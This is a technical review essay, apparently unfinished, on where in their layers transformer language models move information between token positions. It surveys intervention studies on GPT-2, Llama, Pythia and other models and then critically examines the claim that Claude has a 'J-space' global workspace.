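The best-documented late movement occurs in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model supplies the missing name after a prompt like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the missing name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

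Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that write the answer using path patching, in which they replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the final prediction without passing through any other head. Three heads, which they call name movers, stood out as raising the right name's score. Two are in the tenth layer and one is in the eleventh, or 75–92% of the model's depth. On average, these heads gave the right name an attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues applied one of the heads' learned weights directly to the state at a name just after the first layer, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

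The heads could copy a name from a state that only one layer had processed, so the content they needed was available at "Mary" almost from the start. Choosing between the two names takes more layers. Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. Four heads in the eighth and ninth layers then carry this information to the last position, mostly as a pointer to the first "John", which shifts the name movers' attention away from that position. Each step depends on the one before, so the copying has to happen in a late layer.

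Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying, much as in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied. The small loss is therefore weak evidence of how much the model depends on late copying. Wang and colleagues explain the whole task with a circuit of 26 heads, which recovers 87% of the logit difference. The circuit is incomplete, because they found sets of heads whose removal affected it and the full model very differently. In GPT-2 medium, a preliminary analysis also found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the names.

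*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that late attention layers are enough for copying entity tokens, but only if they can also attend to the words around the entity. Those words could hold information from which the model can recover the name, or they could direct the last position's attention to the name. In GPT-2 small, the pointer directs that attention.

### Questions that need two facts

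We might expect a model to move information in late layers when it has to find one fact before it can look up another. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late* with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. They studied six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers, and excluded questions that a model could answer with the song or the first relation missing.

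Biran and colleagues read the states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a different prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the state represents. In 46–75% of the correctly answered questions, they could decode the intermediate entity (such as "John Lennon") at the last token of the entity the question started from (such as "Imagine"). The intermediate entity first became decodable on average at 14–34% of the depth. To detect the transfer to the last position, they combined Patchscopes with attention knockout in windows of seven layers and with decoding of each block's update. At least one method detected the transfer in 78–97% of these questions, on average at 31–40% of the depth. The answer became decodable at the last position at 38–51% of the depth.

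Feed-forward blocks, which cannot read other positions, ranked the answer first more often than attention blocks did. The model thus seems to retrieve the second fact mostly from its weights, at the last position, after the transfer. This retrieval depends on an intermediate result but needs little more information from the prompt.

These averages record when each method first detected a transfer, so they don't rule out later ones. In 10–29% of the correct cases, the answer ranked first in an attention block's update, on average at 62–83% of the depth, and some of those updates may have drawn on other positions. The order of the steps is also less clear than the account suggests. In three of the six models, the answer became decodable at the last position slightly earlier, on average, than "John Lennon", although the two averages cover different sets of questions.

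Training may favour moving information early because late layers sometimes lack the knowledge needed to use it. Biran and colleagues took a state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. For 32–66% of the questions that a model had got wrong despite knowing both facts, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This criterion is generous, since a 32-layer model offers 496 such choices. Still, the result suggests that late layers sometimes lack knowledge that earlier layers could have supplied, in which case a name that arrives late has missed the layers that could have used it.

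### Mental arithmetic

Llemma-7B needed the earlier positions almost to its last layers, but Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found a very short transfer in Llama-3-8B, another 32-layer model. They asked how little movement between positions is enough for sums such as "42 + 20 − 15", answered in one token without written steps. Their method imposes three restrictions on the same run:

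- For the first 15 layers, no position receives information about the other numbers. They replace each state with its average over many sums that have the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The average still reflects the form of the problem.
- In the next two layers, the last position can read every other position. The others can read only themselves and the marker at the start of the text.
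- In all remaining layers, the last position can also read only itself and the start marker.

Under these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that it normally got right. The two open layers lie at 47–53% of the model's depth. Starting the transfer one layer later or ending it one layer sooner destroyed performance. Blocking the last position's reads in the first of these layers also caused large losses on every task when the rest of the model ran normally, so the model does use this route. Five of the 64 heads in the two layers were enough to keep accuracy at 95.5%, and three of those five each read one of the three numbers.

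Mamidanna and colleagues also found that removing attention to the start marker severely hurt performance, and they therefore always left it open. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz applied noise to all earlier positions in Llemma, so part of its late dependence may have been on the start marker rather than the numbers. Differences between the models may account for the rest, but no experiment has applied both methods to the same model.

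The two-layer transfer does not extend to every way of posing a sum. When sums appeared as short word problems or Python programs, Llama-3-8B under the same restrictions solved at most 2% of those it normally got right. This doesn't show that such prompts need late reads, because their words may have to combine in the early layers, where the method blocks movement between positions. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed longer transfers, at 28–50% and 32–61% of the depth, and still kept only 62% and 65% of their correct two-number additions. All these models have a single token for each number up to 100. Mamidanna and colleagues did not test models that split numbers into digits, which would first have to assemble the digits.

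### Examples in the prompt

A model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, looked for the layer after which the examples are no longer needed. They prompted four models, of about three to seven billion parameters each, with five examples of translation between English and French, followed by a new sentence to translate. From a chosen layer onwards, they blocked all attention to the examples, and in some runs also to the instructions.

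When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the translation examples from a given layer onward, LLaMA-7B's translations stopped improving once the block began at about layer 14 of 32 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French. BLOOM-3B reached that point at layers 15–20 of 30, and GPT-Neo 2.7B at about layer 25 of 32. Just before that point, starting the block one layer later could raise the score by more than 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. Sia and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the task in these middle layers and no longer needs the examples after them.

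They then also blocked attention to the sentence being translated, so the models could attend only to the words they had already generated. The models now needed their inputs until much later layers, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never regained normal quality, whichever layer the block began at. The comparison is unusually clean because the model and the task stay the same. Information about what to do reaches the answering position by the middle layers, but the model keeps using the text to be translated up to the top layers. Each new French word depends on a different part of the English sentence, so a single transfer cannot supply the whole answer.

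When a prompt teaches a task through examples, attention in late layers still helps restrict the answer to the task's labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that favour the correct label over the wrong ones from heads that favour all of the task's labels over other words. In a sentiment task, the second group raises both "positive" and "negative" over unrelated words. These heads sit in deeper layers than the first group, and the labels begin to outscore other words much later than the correct label begins to outscore the wrong ones.

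### Names and descriptions of answer options

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that scores answer options instead of generating text. Its input is a text, a question and several options, each with a name and a description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes one score at each marker. Unlike in a language model, each position can attend to both earlier and later positions.

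When Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another option's description, a model they had fine-tuned still chose the option with the right name in 66.9% of 320 questions, despite the mismatched description. Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14–17 (50–64% of the depth) cut this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the names in their original places stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers from reading the descriptions in the same layers raised the share that followed the name to 86.2%. The markers read both the name and the description in the middle layers, and the model's choice follows the stronger signal.

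Before running the experiments, they predicted that information would move from the names to the markers in the first third of the network. Patching gave results consistent with the knockouts. Restoring a marker's normal state repaired little of the damage before layer 13 and most of it from about layer 16. After that, restoring the name tokens helped less and less. No single head was responsible, and how much attention a head gave to the names did not predict how much removing it mattered (correlation 0.01).

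Blocking the markers from reading the text in all 28 layers left accuracy unchanged at 90.3%. Since the text usually decides which option is right, its content must reach the markers by another route. Question or option tokens could relay it, or the markers could collect it in two additional layers that follow the 28 and also move information between positions. Skipping those two layers lowered accuracy by less than one point, so neither experiment alone shows which route it takes. The questions were synthetic and short, averaging about 100 tokens, and the result is for one architecture.

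### Long texts, images and reasoning traces

To test retrieval from long texts, researchers hide a passage, the "needle", among many irrelevant ones and ask the model to reproduce it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes how to find the heads responsible, called retrieval heads, by counting how often the token a head retrieves belongs to the needle. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that masking retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text and zero for images on contexts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. This shows that the model depends on these heads, but not which layers they are in.

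*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies a related task, counting the needles (target items) in a long text, and places the transfer roughly in the middle layers. Heads there attend from the answering position to many needles and combine what they read. Removing these heads changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in a Qwen model and by 24.7% in a Gemma model, compared with 4–6% for random heads from the same layers. Each needle's state already contains its place in the running count, so earlier positions do part of the counting before the transfer. A model can therefore finish gathering information by the middle layers even when every item matters, if other positions accumulate the result.

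The route information takes varies among models that process images along with text. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked the last position in Qwen3-VL-4B from reading the image at every layer. This had almost no effect because the text tokens had already absorbed the visual information the answer needed. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked every token after the image from reading the part that showed an object, four layers at a time. This hurt LLaVA models most in early to middle layers and barely affected them in later ones, while it hurt InternVL most in middle to later layers. The task was the same, so the difference must come from the models themselves, perhaps from how their developers trained them.

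Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and later steps may depend on sentences far back. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined 20 solutions to ten competition problems, written by a 48-layer, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate the attention of all later sentences on a few earlier ones. These heads are more common in later layers, and the paper's main example is about 75% of the way through the model. Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check a result receive most of this attention, while calculations receive little. Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did.

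This suggests late reading, but Bogdan and colleagues identified the heads by their attention weights, which Khan and colleagues found can be useless for judging a single head. A causal test blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how later sentences changed. Its results correlated only weakly (0.20 on average) with those of resampling, in which the model writes the solution again from that sentence onwards. The test also blocked attention in all layers at once, so it can't show at which depth the reading happens. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) had earlier found a similar drift with depth. In step-by-step reasoning, heads whose output continues word pairs from the prompt typically appear only after the sixteenth layer.

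### What predicts late movement

The table gives the depth at which each study located the reading. The studies used different methods, so the values in the last column can't be compared across rows.

| Task | Model | Share of depth | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | GPT-2 small | 75–92% | 5% lower logit difference without the three heads, because others take over |
| Two-hop questions | six Llama and Pythia models | 31–40% (first detected) | transfer detected in 78–97% of correct cases |
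| Adding three numbers | Llama-3-8B | 47–53% | 99.5% of correct answers survive with reads only here |
| Adding two numbers | Pythia-6.9B | 28–50% | 62% of correct answers survive |
| Adding two numbers | GPT-J | 32–61% | 65% of correct answers survive |
| Translation, reading the examples | LLaMA-7B | up to 44–56% | little or no loss if blocked afterwards |
| Translation, reading the examples | GPT-Neo 2.7B | up to about 78% | little or no loss if blocked afterwards |
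| Translation, reading the source sentence | LLaMA-7B, GPT-Neo 2.7B | up to the top | quality never returns to normal |
| Reading option names | Laya | 50–64% | choices that follow a misplaced name fall from 66.9% to 16.2% |
| Counting passages in a long text | Qwen, Gemma | middle layers | count changes by 54.5% and 24.7% |
| Locating an object in an image | LLaVA | early to middle | little loss from blocking later layers |
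| Locating an object in an image | InternVL | middle to later | largest loss in these layers |
| Long reasoning traces | Qwen-14B, trained to reason | mostly later layers | larger loss than from removing random heads |

Reproducing material from the prompt is the best single predictor that a task still moves information between positions in late layers. This fits name copying in GPT-2 small and translation, which reproduces the source sentence in another language. It would also explain why noise in the late layers made summaries worse. The evidence is still thin, since the only circuit worked out head by head is in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019.

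Whether a task needs every token is a much weaker predictor of whether information still moves between positions in late layers. Llama-3-8B needs all three numbers to compute a sum, but it collects them in two middle layers. The counting models also gather their needles in middle layers. Translation differs in that its answer is long, and the model must decide where in the source to read for each new word.

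A task seems to need late movement between positions when an intermediate result determines which position to read from. GPT-2 small can't copy "Mary" until it has ruled out "John", so it copies the name late. In a two-hop question, the model uses the intermediate result to look up a fact stored in its weights, so it can finish at the last position without reading from other positions again.

Small size probably contributes to late movement in GPT-2 small, where a chain of about four dependent steps takes up a large part of the 12 layers. Size does not explain the differences among larger models. GPT-Neo and BLOOM are about the same size, but GPT-Neo needed access to its examples until a much later layer. Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers and transfer the same kind of information, but Llama-3-8B does so over two layers and Pythia-6.9B over seven.

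A late layer that reads from another position may be reading information computed much earlier. The name movers retrieve information that was already present at "Mary" after the first layer, so freezing the state there early on should leave them enough to copy. The late layers of Mistral-7B on SQuAD and the few highest layers of Llama 3.1 70B remain stronger candidates for supplying new content to other positions.

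## Is the content that moves between positions a privileged set?

The studies so far followed particular items, such as a country, a name or a number, from one position to another. They don't show whether a model treats everything it moves alike. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that it does not. They claim that certain attention heads in Claude specialise in passing on the J-space, the small set of word-linked representations that they identify as the model's workspace. They have good evidence that such heads exist, but it is less certain that the J-space is a separate channel, and much information moves between positions without it.

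### The Jacobian lens

Several of the recall studies decoded a middle-layer state as if it were the final one, a method called the logit lens. This works poorly in early layers, which may represent a word differently from the last layer. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating how the remaining layers would transform the state.

Suppose a researcher nudges the state $x_t^l$ slightly in some direction. The nudge passes through the later layers and shifts the final state at position $t$ and at later positions. If the nudge is small, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over starting positions $t$, over target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 texts:

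$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_l\, x^l)\big).$$

In words, $J_l$ records how much each entry of a final state changes, on average, per unit of change in each entry of a state at layer $l$. The usual rescaling and unembedding then turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the target was the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

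Averaging over texts separates a state's general tendency to bring up a word from its effect in one text. For example, a nudge in one direction might raise the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts, while a nudge in another direction might raise it by 6 in the first text and lower it by 3 in each of the others. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens links only the first direction to "spider".

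The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept for a random one of the same type produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

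Two features of the lens limit what it can show about movement. The texts were 128 tokens long, so the lens captures influence over at most 127 positions. The average also combines a state's effect on the prediction at its own position with its effect on later ones. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that kept only one of these effects and found broadly similar results, so the directions that matter for later positions seem to be much the same as those that matter locally.

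### The J-space

For each token $w$ in the vocabulary, the lens defines a direction $v_w$ in the residual stream, which is the row for $w$ in the matrix $W_U J_l$. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these directions typically span the whole stream, and combining enough of them can reproduce any state. The J-space therefore cannot be a reserved part of the vector. It consists of the states that a few of the directions can build:

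$$x = \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k,$$

where $S$ is a small set of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. A state's J-space component is the nearest vector of this form, and the rest of the state lies outside the J-space.

In the middle layers, about 25 J-space directions are active at a typical position, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the states. The number of separate ideas is smaller. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far showed up at any given comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly all of them showed up once the model had read the first few, so the J-space seemed to hold the category rather than a record of the list.

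To test whether the J-space component has a special role, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into its J-space component, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Replacing one item's J-space component with another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, rescaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

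A similar test on two-step questions gave 61% for the J-space component and 28% for the remainder. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values reduced the second figure to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space in later layers. This is good evidence that naming a concept or reasoning with it depends heavily on a small, identifiable part of a state, at least for concepts that have a single-token name.

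### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues relabel the layers on a scale from 0 to 100, so that L38 lies 38% of the way through the model. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, which places any boundary only to within about four points. They divide the model into three bands:

| Band | Approximate layers | What the lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| Early, or "sensory" | L0–L38 | mostly noise |
| Workspace | L38–L92 | concepts that are often absent from both the input and the next word |
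| Final, or "motor" | above L92 | the token the model is about to produce |

Several measurements change at roughly the same two depths. From about L38, the lens's scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the J-lens directions, which had been crowded into a small part of the residual stream, spread out over most of it. In the last few layers, the lens's next-token accuracy rises sharply. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the upper boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one.

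They also measured persistence, meaning how often the token ranked first at one position was still first a few positions later, and compared it with a version in which they shuffled the positions. Persistence was close to the shuffled level in the early layers, rose sharply near L38, peaked in the middle of the workspace band and fell back towards the shuffled level in the final layers. A concept such as "citrus" can thus remain active over several tokens in the middle layers, while the top-ranked word in the final layers changes from position to position.

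The persistence of a concept across neighbouring positions is weak evidence that it moved between them, because each position may read it from the same earlier source or recompute it independently. Contents also spread unevenly. When the model had to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out $3^2 - 2$, the citrus concept was active at some tokens and the answer at others. At tokens where one was active, the other was active only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. Two simple concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance. A demanding calculation seems to dominate the J-space at one position while a neighbouring position holds something else, which would be odd if all positions shared a single workspace.

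One experiment located the lower boundary without relying on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", the researchers replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state at that position lay between the two countries, in proportion to the mixture. From about L38, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the mixture crossed a threshold. The model's processing therefore does change around this depth, even if the lens exaggerates the change.

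### Amplification across layers

Gurnee and colleagues tested broadcast both to later layers at the same position and to other positions, mainly by examining the model's weights.

To test broadcast across layers, they fed a single direction $v$ into the next feed-forward block and compared the length of the output with the typical length for random directions $u$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{FFN}_{l+1}(v) \rVert}{\text{median}_u \lVert \text{FFN}_{l+1}(u) \rVert}.$$

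The gain for J-lens directions was close to 1 before the workspace band, rose to about 10 within it and fell again in the final layers. Directions written by individual neurons in the preceding layer stayed near 1 throughout. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a difference of about a hundredfold in some parts of the network, but that figure describes the connections between J-space patterns and other components, not the gain.

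Both figures describe how the weights could respond to a direction. In a real forward pass, the block receives a whole state, and the other information in that state can change how strongly the block responds to any one direction. The test also measures only how widely information is read at the position that already holds it, because a feed-forward block never combines positions.

A related analysis took a large set of directions learned from the model's activity and divided it into six equal groups by how closely each direction aligned with the J-space. It then matched each feed-forward neuron's input weights to the most similar direction in the set. If alignment made no difference, each group would match about 17% of the neurons. In the early part of the workspace band, up to 42% matched the most closely aligned group and 6% matched the least aligned. For output weights, the skew toward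 the most aligned group peaked later in the band. Neurons thus appear to read from the J-space mostly where it first forms and write to it mostly closer to the output.

### Heads that relay the J-space

To find heads that pass J-space contents between positions, Gurnee and colleagues scored every head in the workspace band on gain and label preservation. Gain measures how strongly the head's value and output matrices transmit J-lens directions compared with random ones. Label preservation measures whether a direction is still recognisable after passing through the head. For a word such as "spider", they passed its direction through the head, ranked the input directions for all the words by similarity to the result, and scored the head by where "spider" ranked (1 for first place, 1/3 for third). They averaged this over many words and compared it with the head's score on random directions,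 so copying all directions equally well does not raise the score.

The relay heads are the top 1% of heads by these criteria. They were concentrated in the first half of the workspace band, roughly L38–L65. The same search for heads that relay other kinds of direction found none as distinctive.

They then set these heads' outputs to zero at every position and compared the effects with those of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

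| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens still in the top 25, at the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions at which the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Trials in which the model reported an injected concept (54% when intact) | 9% | no loss |

For the last measure, they told the model that a thought might have been planted in its activations, added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" in the user's part of the conversation, and asked the model what it detected. The model answered at a later position, so information about the injected word had to move there. The drop from 54% to 9% is the study's most direct evidence that particular heads move J-space contents between positions.

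However, the concept was artificial, and the heads had been selected because their weights copy this kind of vector well. The result confirms that the selected heads do what their weights suggest, but the model may handle concepts that arise in ordinary text partly by other routes. The test on ordinary text suggests that it does, since 67% of the leading J-lens tokens survived even at the worst layers. Other heads must relay these tokens, or each position must work them out for itself. Setting outputs to zero is also a harsh intervention, as the work on self-repair showed, but the random-head control partly accounts for this.

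### What moves without the J-space

If the J-space held everything that moves between positions, removing it would damage any task that depends on earlier text. Removing the most active J-lens directions cut performance on two-step questions, translation and summarisation to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But it had almost no effect on SQuAD, even when Gurnee and colleagues removed them over the widest range of layers. On SQuAD, attention must bring a phrase from the paragraph, or a pointer to it, to the position where the model answers. The procedure spared words that the model was likely to write next, which may have protected some of this information, but probably not everything needed to find the phrase.

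In a clearer case, the model had to continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines at roughly the right column, which required information about the earlier lines and the number of characters so far. Across eleven passages, number tokens almost never appeared in the lens during this task. In one passage with lines of 46 characters, swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties, at every position, did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model directly for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model could use the same information in both tasks, but the information entered the J-space only when the model was asked for it.

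Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens directions with the weight matrices in attention heads. The directions matched the matrices that determine what a head moves (value and output) much more strongly than those that determine which positions it attends to (query and key). Other signals may therefore do more to guide attention. One example is the pointer that steers name copying in GPT-2 small. It also has to move between positions, but it doesn't have to correspond to any word.

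A more defensible claim is that the J-space is a privileged format for contents the model may have to name or use in a new way, and that some heads specialise in relaying these contents. Fluent prediction also relies on information from earlier positions, but much of it travels in other forms.

### Why the band outlasts the movement

The relay heads lie at about the depth where intervention studies found movement in other models. The workspace band extends much further.

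| Finding | Model | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Relay heads concentrated | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 38–65% |
| Workspace band | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 38–92% |
| First sign of the intermediate fact at the last position | six Llama and Pythia models | 31–40% |
| Transfer of three numbers to the last position | Llama-3-8B | 47–53% |
| Skipping a layer at earlier positions has little further effect | Llama 3.1 70B | beyond about 50%, except at the very top |
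| Noise at earlier positions no longer harms answers about capitals | three models with 32 layers | beyond about 63–78% |

Most likely, the band shows where contents remain readable and useful, while the interventions show where they still affect other positions. In the late part of the band, each position would then work on contents already in its residual stream, as in the two-phase account.

An arithmetic example supports this. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at the last position of the prompt in Opus 4.5. The first reached the top rank at around L71, the second about eight points later and the third only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced each value with another at a single layer, which changed the answer when that layer was at about the depth where the lens had shown the value. The model was computing in successive steps well past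 its middle layers, and at least the last two steps could run at one position without new information from other positions.

Content in the late part of the band also appears to be tied more directly to the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a country without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country's J-lens direction at L38–L54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to mention it when told to name a different one. Removing the direction at L75–L92 made the model less likely to say the country's name under either instruction. So the model used the early J-space content to make a further decision, whereas the late content mostly made it more likely to say a particular word.

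The concentration of relay heads in the first half may also be partly an artefact of how they were found. Gurnee and colleagues note that the J-lens directions occupy fewer dimensions there, so a single head, which reads only a small part of the state, can carry a larger share of them. In later layers, the same content might be spread across many heads, none of which would stand out. If so, the absence of prominent relay heads above L65 doesn't show that relaying stops there.

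The models and tasks differ as well. The intervention studies used open models, mostly much smaller and older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many of their prompts needed only a short answer. The depth of the boundary also varied among these models. Nobody has yet frozen the earlier positions of a Claude model at, for example, L65 and checked whether its J-space contents at later positions change. A test using the Jacobians would take less compute. The researchers already computed versions of the lens restricted to the current position or to later ones, but compared them only by how well they revealed and altered concepts. Comparing the size of a state's effects on the current position and on later ones, layer by layer, would show where its influence on later positions fades.

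### Synergy and ignition

Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues, whose work Gurnee and colleagues cite, used a different method to look for a hub in the middle layers. The method, integrated information decomposition, separates redundant from synergistic information. Information is redundant if each of two sources provides it, and synergistic if only the two together do. If two coins are flipped, for example, you can't tell whether they match by looking at one coin, but you can by looking at both. They found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, between more redundant early and late layers, and they also relate it to global workspace theory.

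Like the workspace band, that result suggests that the middle of the network is important, and it does not depend on the Jacobian lens. However, synergy measures how much information a model's components carry jointly, so it can show that the model combines information in its middle layers, but not which positions the information came from or how many other processes can use the result.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) looked for ignition, the abrupt entry of a content into the workspace. Rahbar trained a simple classifier at every layer to recover a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the state at the last token. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifiers' accuracy across the layers and used its steepness, $\beta$, as the index. A high $\beta$ means the property becomes easy to read out within a few layers. Mean steepness was 130.0 in ordinary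 transformers and 68.7 in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. With shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to detect, it was 11.8.

The average steepness values are hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, a curve completes most of its rise within $4.39/\beta$ layers, which gives 0.03 layers for the transformers, 0.06 for Mamba and 0.37 even for the shuffled labels. A model has no states between one layer and the next, so the data can't resolve rises this fast. The averages also include fits that reached the highest steepness the procedure allowed. Rahbar reports that the gap between the architectures widens without those fits, which suggests that the difference is real, but not that its size is meaningful.

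The theory's more specific predictions had less support. Rahbar expected clearer inputs to produce steeper curves, as they do in the brain, but the results did not confirm this. Huginn, which applies the same layers repeatedly, was expected to show the strongest ignition. Its steepness across depth was 111.0, lower than that of the ordinary transformers, though it reached 234.8 across repetitions. Each classifier also reads only one position, so the index measures how suddenly a property becomes readable there. It would be just as high if the property never reached any other position.

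The experiment with mixed country names is closer to the test used on people, because it varies the strength of the input and tests for an abrupt response. But it too examined only one position, the one holding the mixed name.

### Small models and the doubts about a separate channel

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether smaller models have a J-space. An independent researcher has since applied their published code to five models with between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters. This informal replication covered the readouts and swaps but not the relay heads. In the two GPT-2 models, the lens could often read the intermediate concept of a two-step question, but swapping that concept did not change the answer in any of 22 attempts. In three Qwen3 models, swaps worked in 32 of 73 attempts. The highest success rate was in a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions.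 This agrees with the finding that Claude's J-space was present before its training as an assistant.

These numbers are small, and GPT-2 and Qwen3 differ in age, data and design, so we can't tell from this comparison what produces a J-space. But GPT-2 small copies names between positions and showed no sign of a causally important J-space, which suggests that information can move between positions without one.

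Part of the evidence for a privileged channel may also follow from how the lens works. It selects directions that, on average, strongly affect later outputs. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the following layers produce that effect, so the lens will tend to select directions that they amplify and pass on. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues randomly rotated the whole set of directions, which keeps their spacing but breaks their relation to the weights. This control shows that the directions are special to the network, but it can't show whether they form a dedicated workspace or just influence outputs more than other directions do.

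Selection can't explain the whole effect, because the same procedure yielded directions with ordinary gain in the first third of the model. The results that don't use the lens to define the effect are more persuasive, including the sharp transition at L38 and the model's inability to report an injected concept once the relay heads were removed.

The boundary of the J-space is also uncertain. The limit of 25 directions is somewhat arbitrary, and because the directions overlap, a state can be broken down in more than one way. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Another method learned some directions from the model's activity that had a higher gain in the early workspace layers than the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the true workspace.

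Other failures are harder to explain. Swapping one country for another redirected the answers to questions about it in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words at the same strength never changed them. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions the lens misses. When Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 computed $(4+17) \times 2 + 7$, the first addition seemed to happen outside the J-space, and most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the states that the lens could not name. Even in a task that uses the J-space, then, much of the information that reaches the answer travels outside it.

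## Which parts of a transformer must a content reach to count as global?

Whether the J-space, or anything else in a transformer, is globally available depends on which consumers must receive it. Workspace theorists have a rough list for the brain, and Dehaene and Naccache include vision, language and motor control among the processors that the workspace connects. A transformer has no such divisions built in. Its consumers could be its heads and feed-forward blocks, its positions, or the abilities that the whole system shows over a conversation, and a content can be global under one of these definitions but local under another.

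One widely cited criterion leaves the choice open. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, features that would make an AI system a stronger candidate for being conscious. The journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026), uses such indicators to inform estimates of how likely a system is to be conscious. In a commentary on the J-space study, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, restate the conditions that come from global workspace theory:

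- Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems that work in parallel, each capable of sophisticated computation.
- Bottleneck: the subsystems connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so a selective attention mechanism has to choose what enters.
- Global broadcast: the workspace sends its information to all the modules.
- Selection: what enters next depends on the workspace's current state, so the workspace can direct the modules through a complex task.

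The broadcast condition has no definite meaning until the modules are specified. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the modules could be the 32 layers or the 1,056 components within them, counting 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block per layer.

| Consumers | Content that first appears after layer 8 | Content that first appears after layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 792 of 1,056 can read it | 132 of 1,056 can read it |
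| Later positions | all can read it, with up to 23 layers left to process it | all can read it, with at most three layers left to process it |
| The whole system over a conversation | can guide many later words before the text expresses it | affects later words mainly through the token it helps to choose |

### Heads and feed-forward blocks

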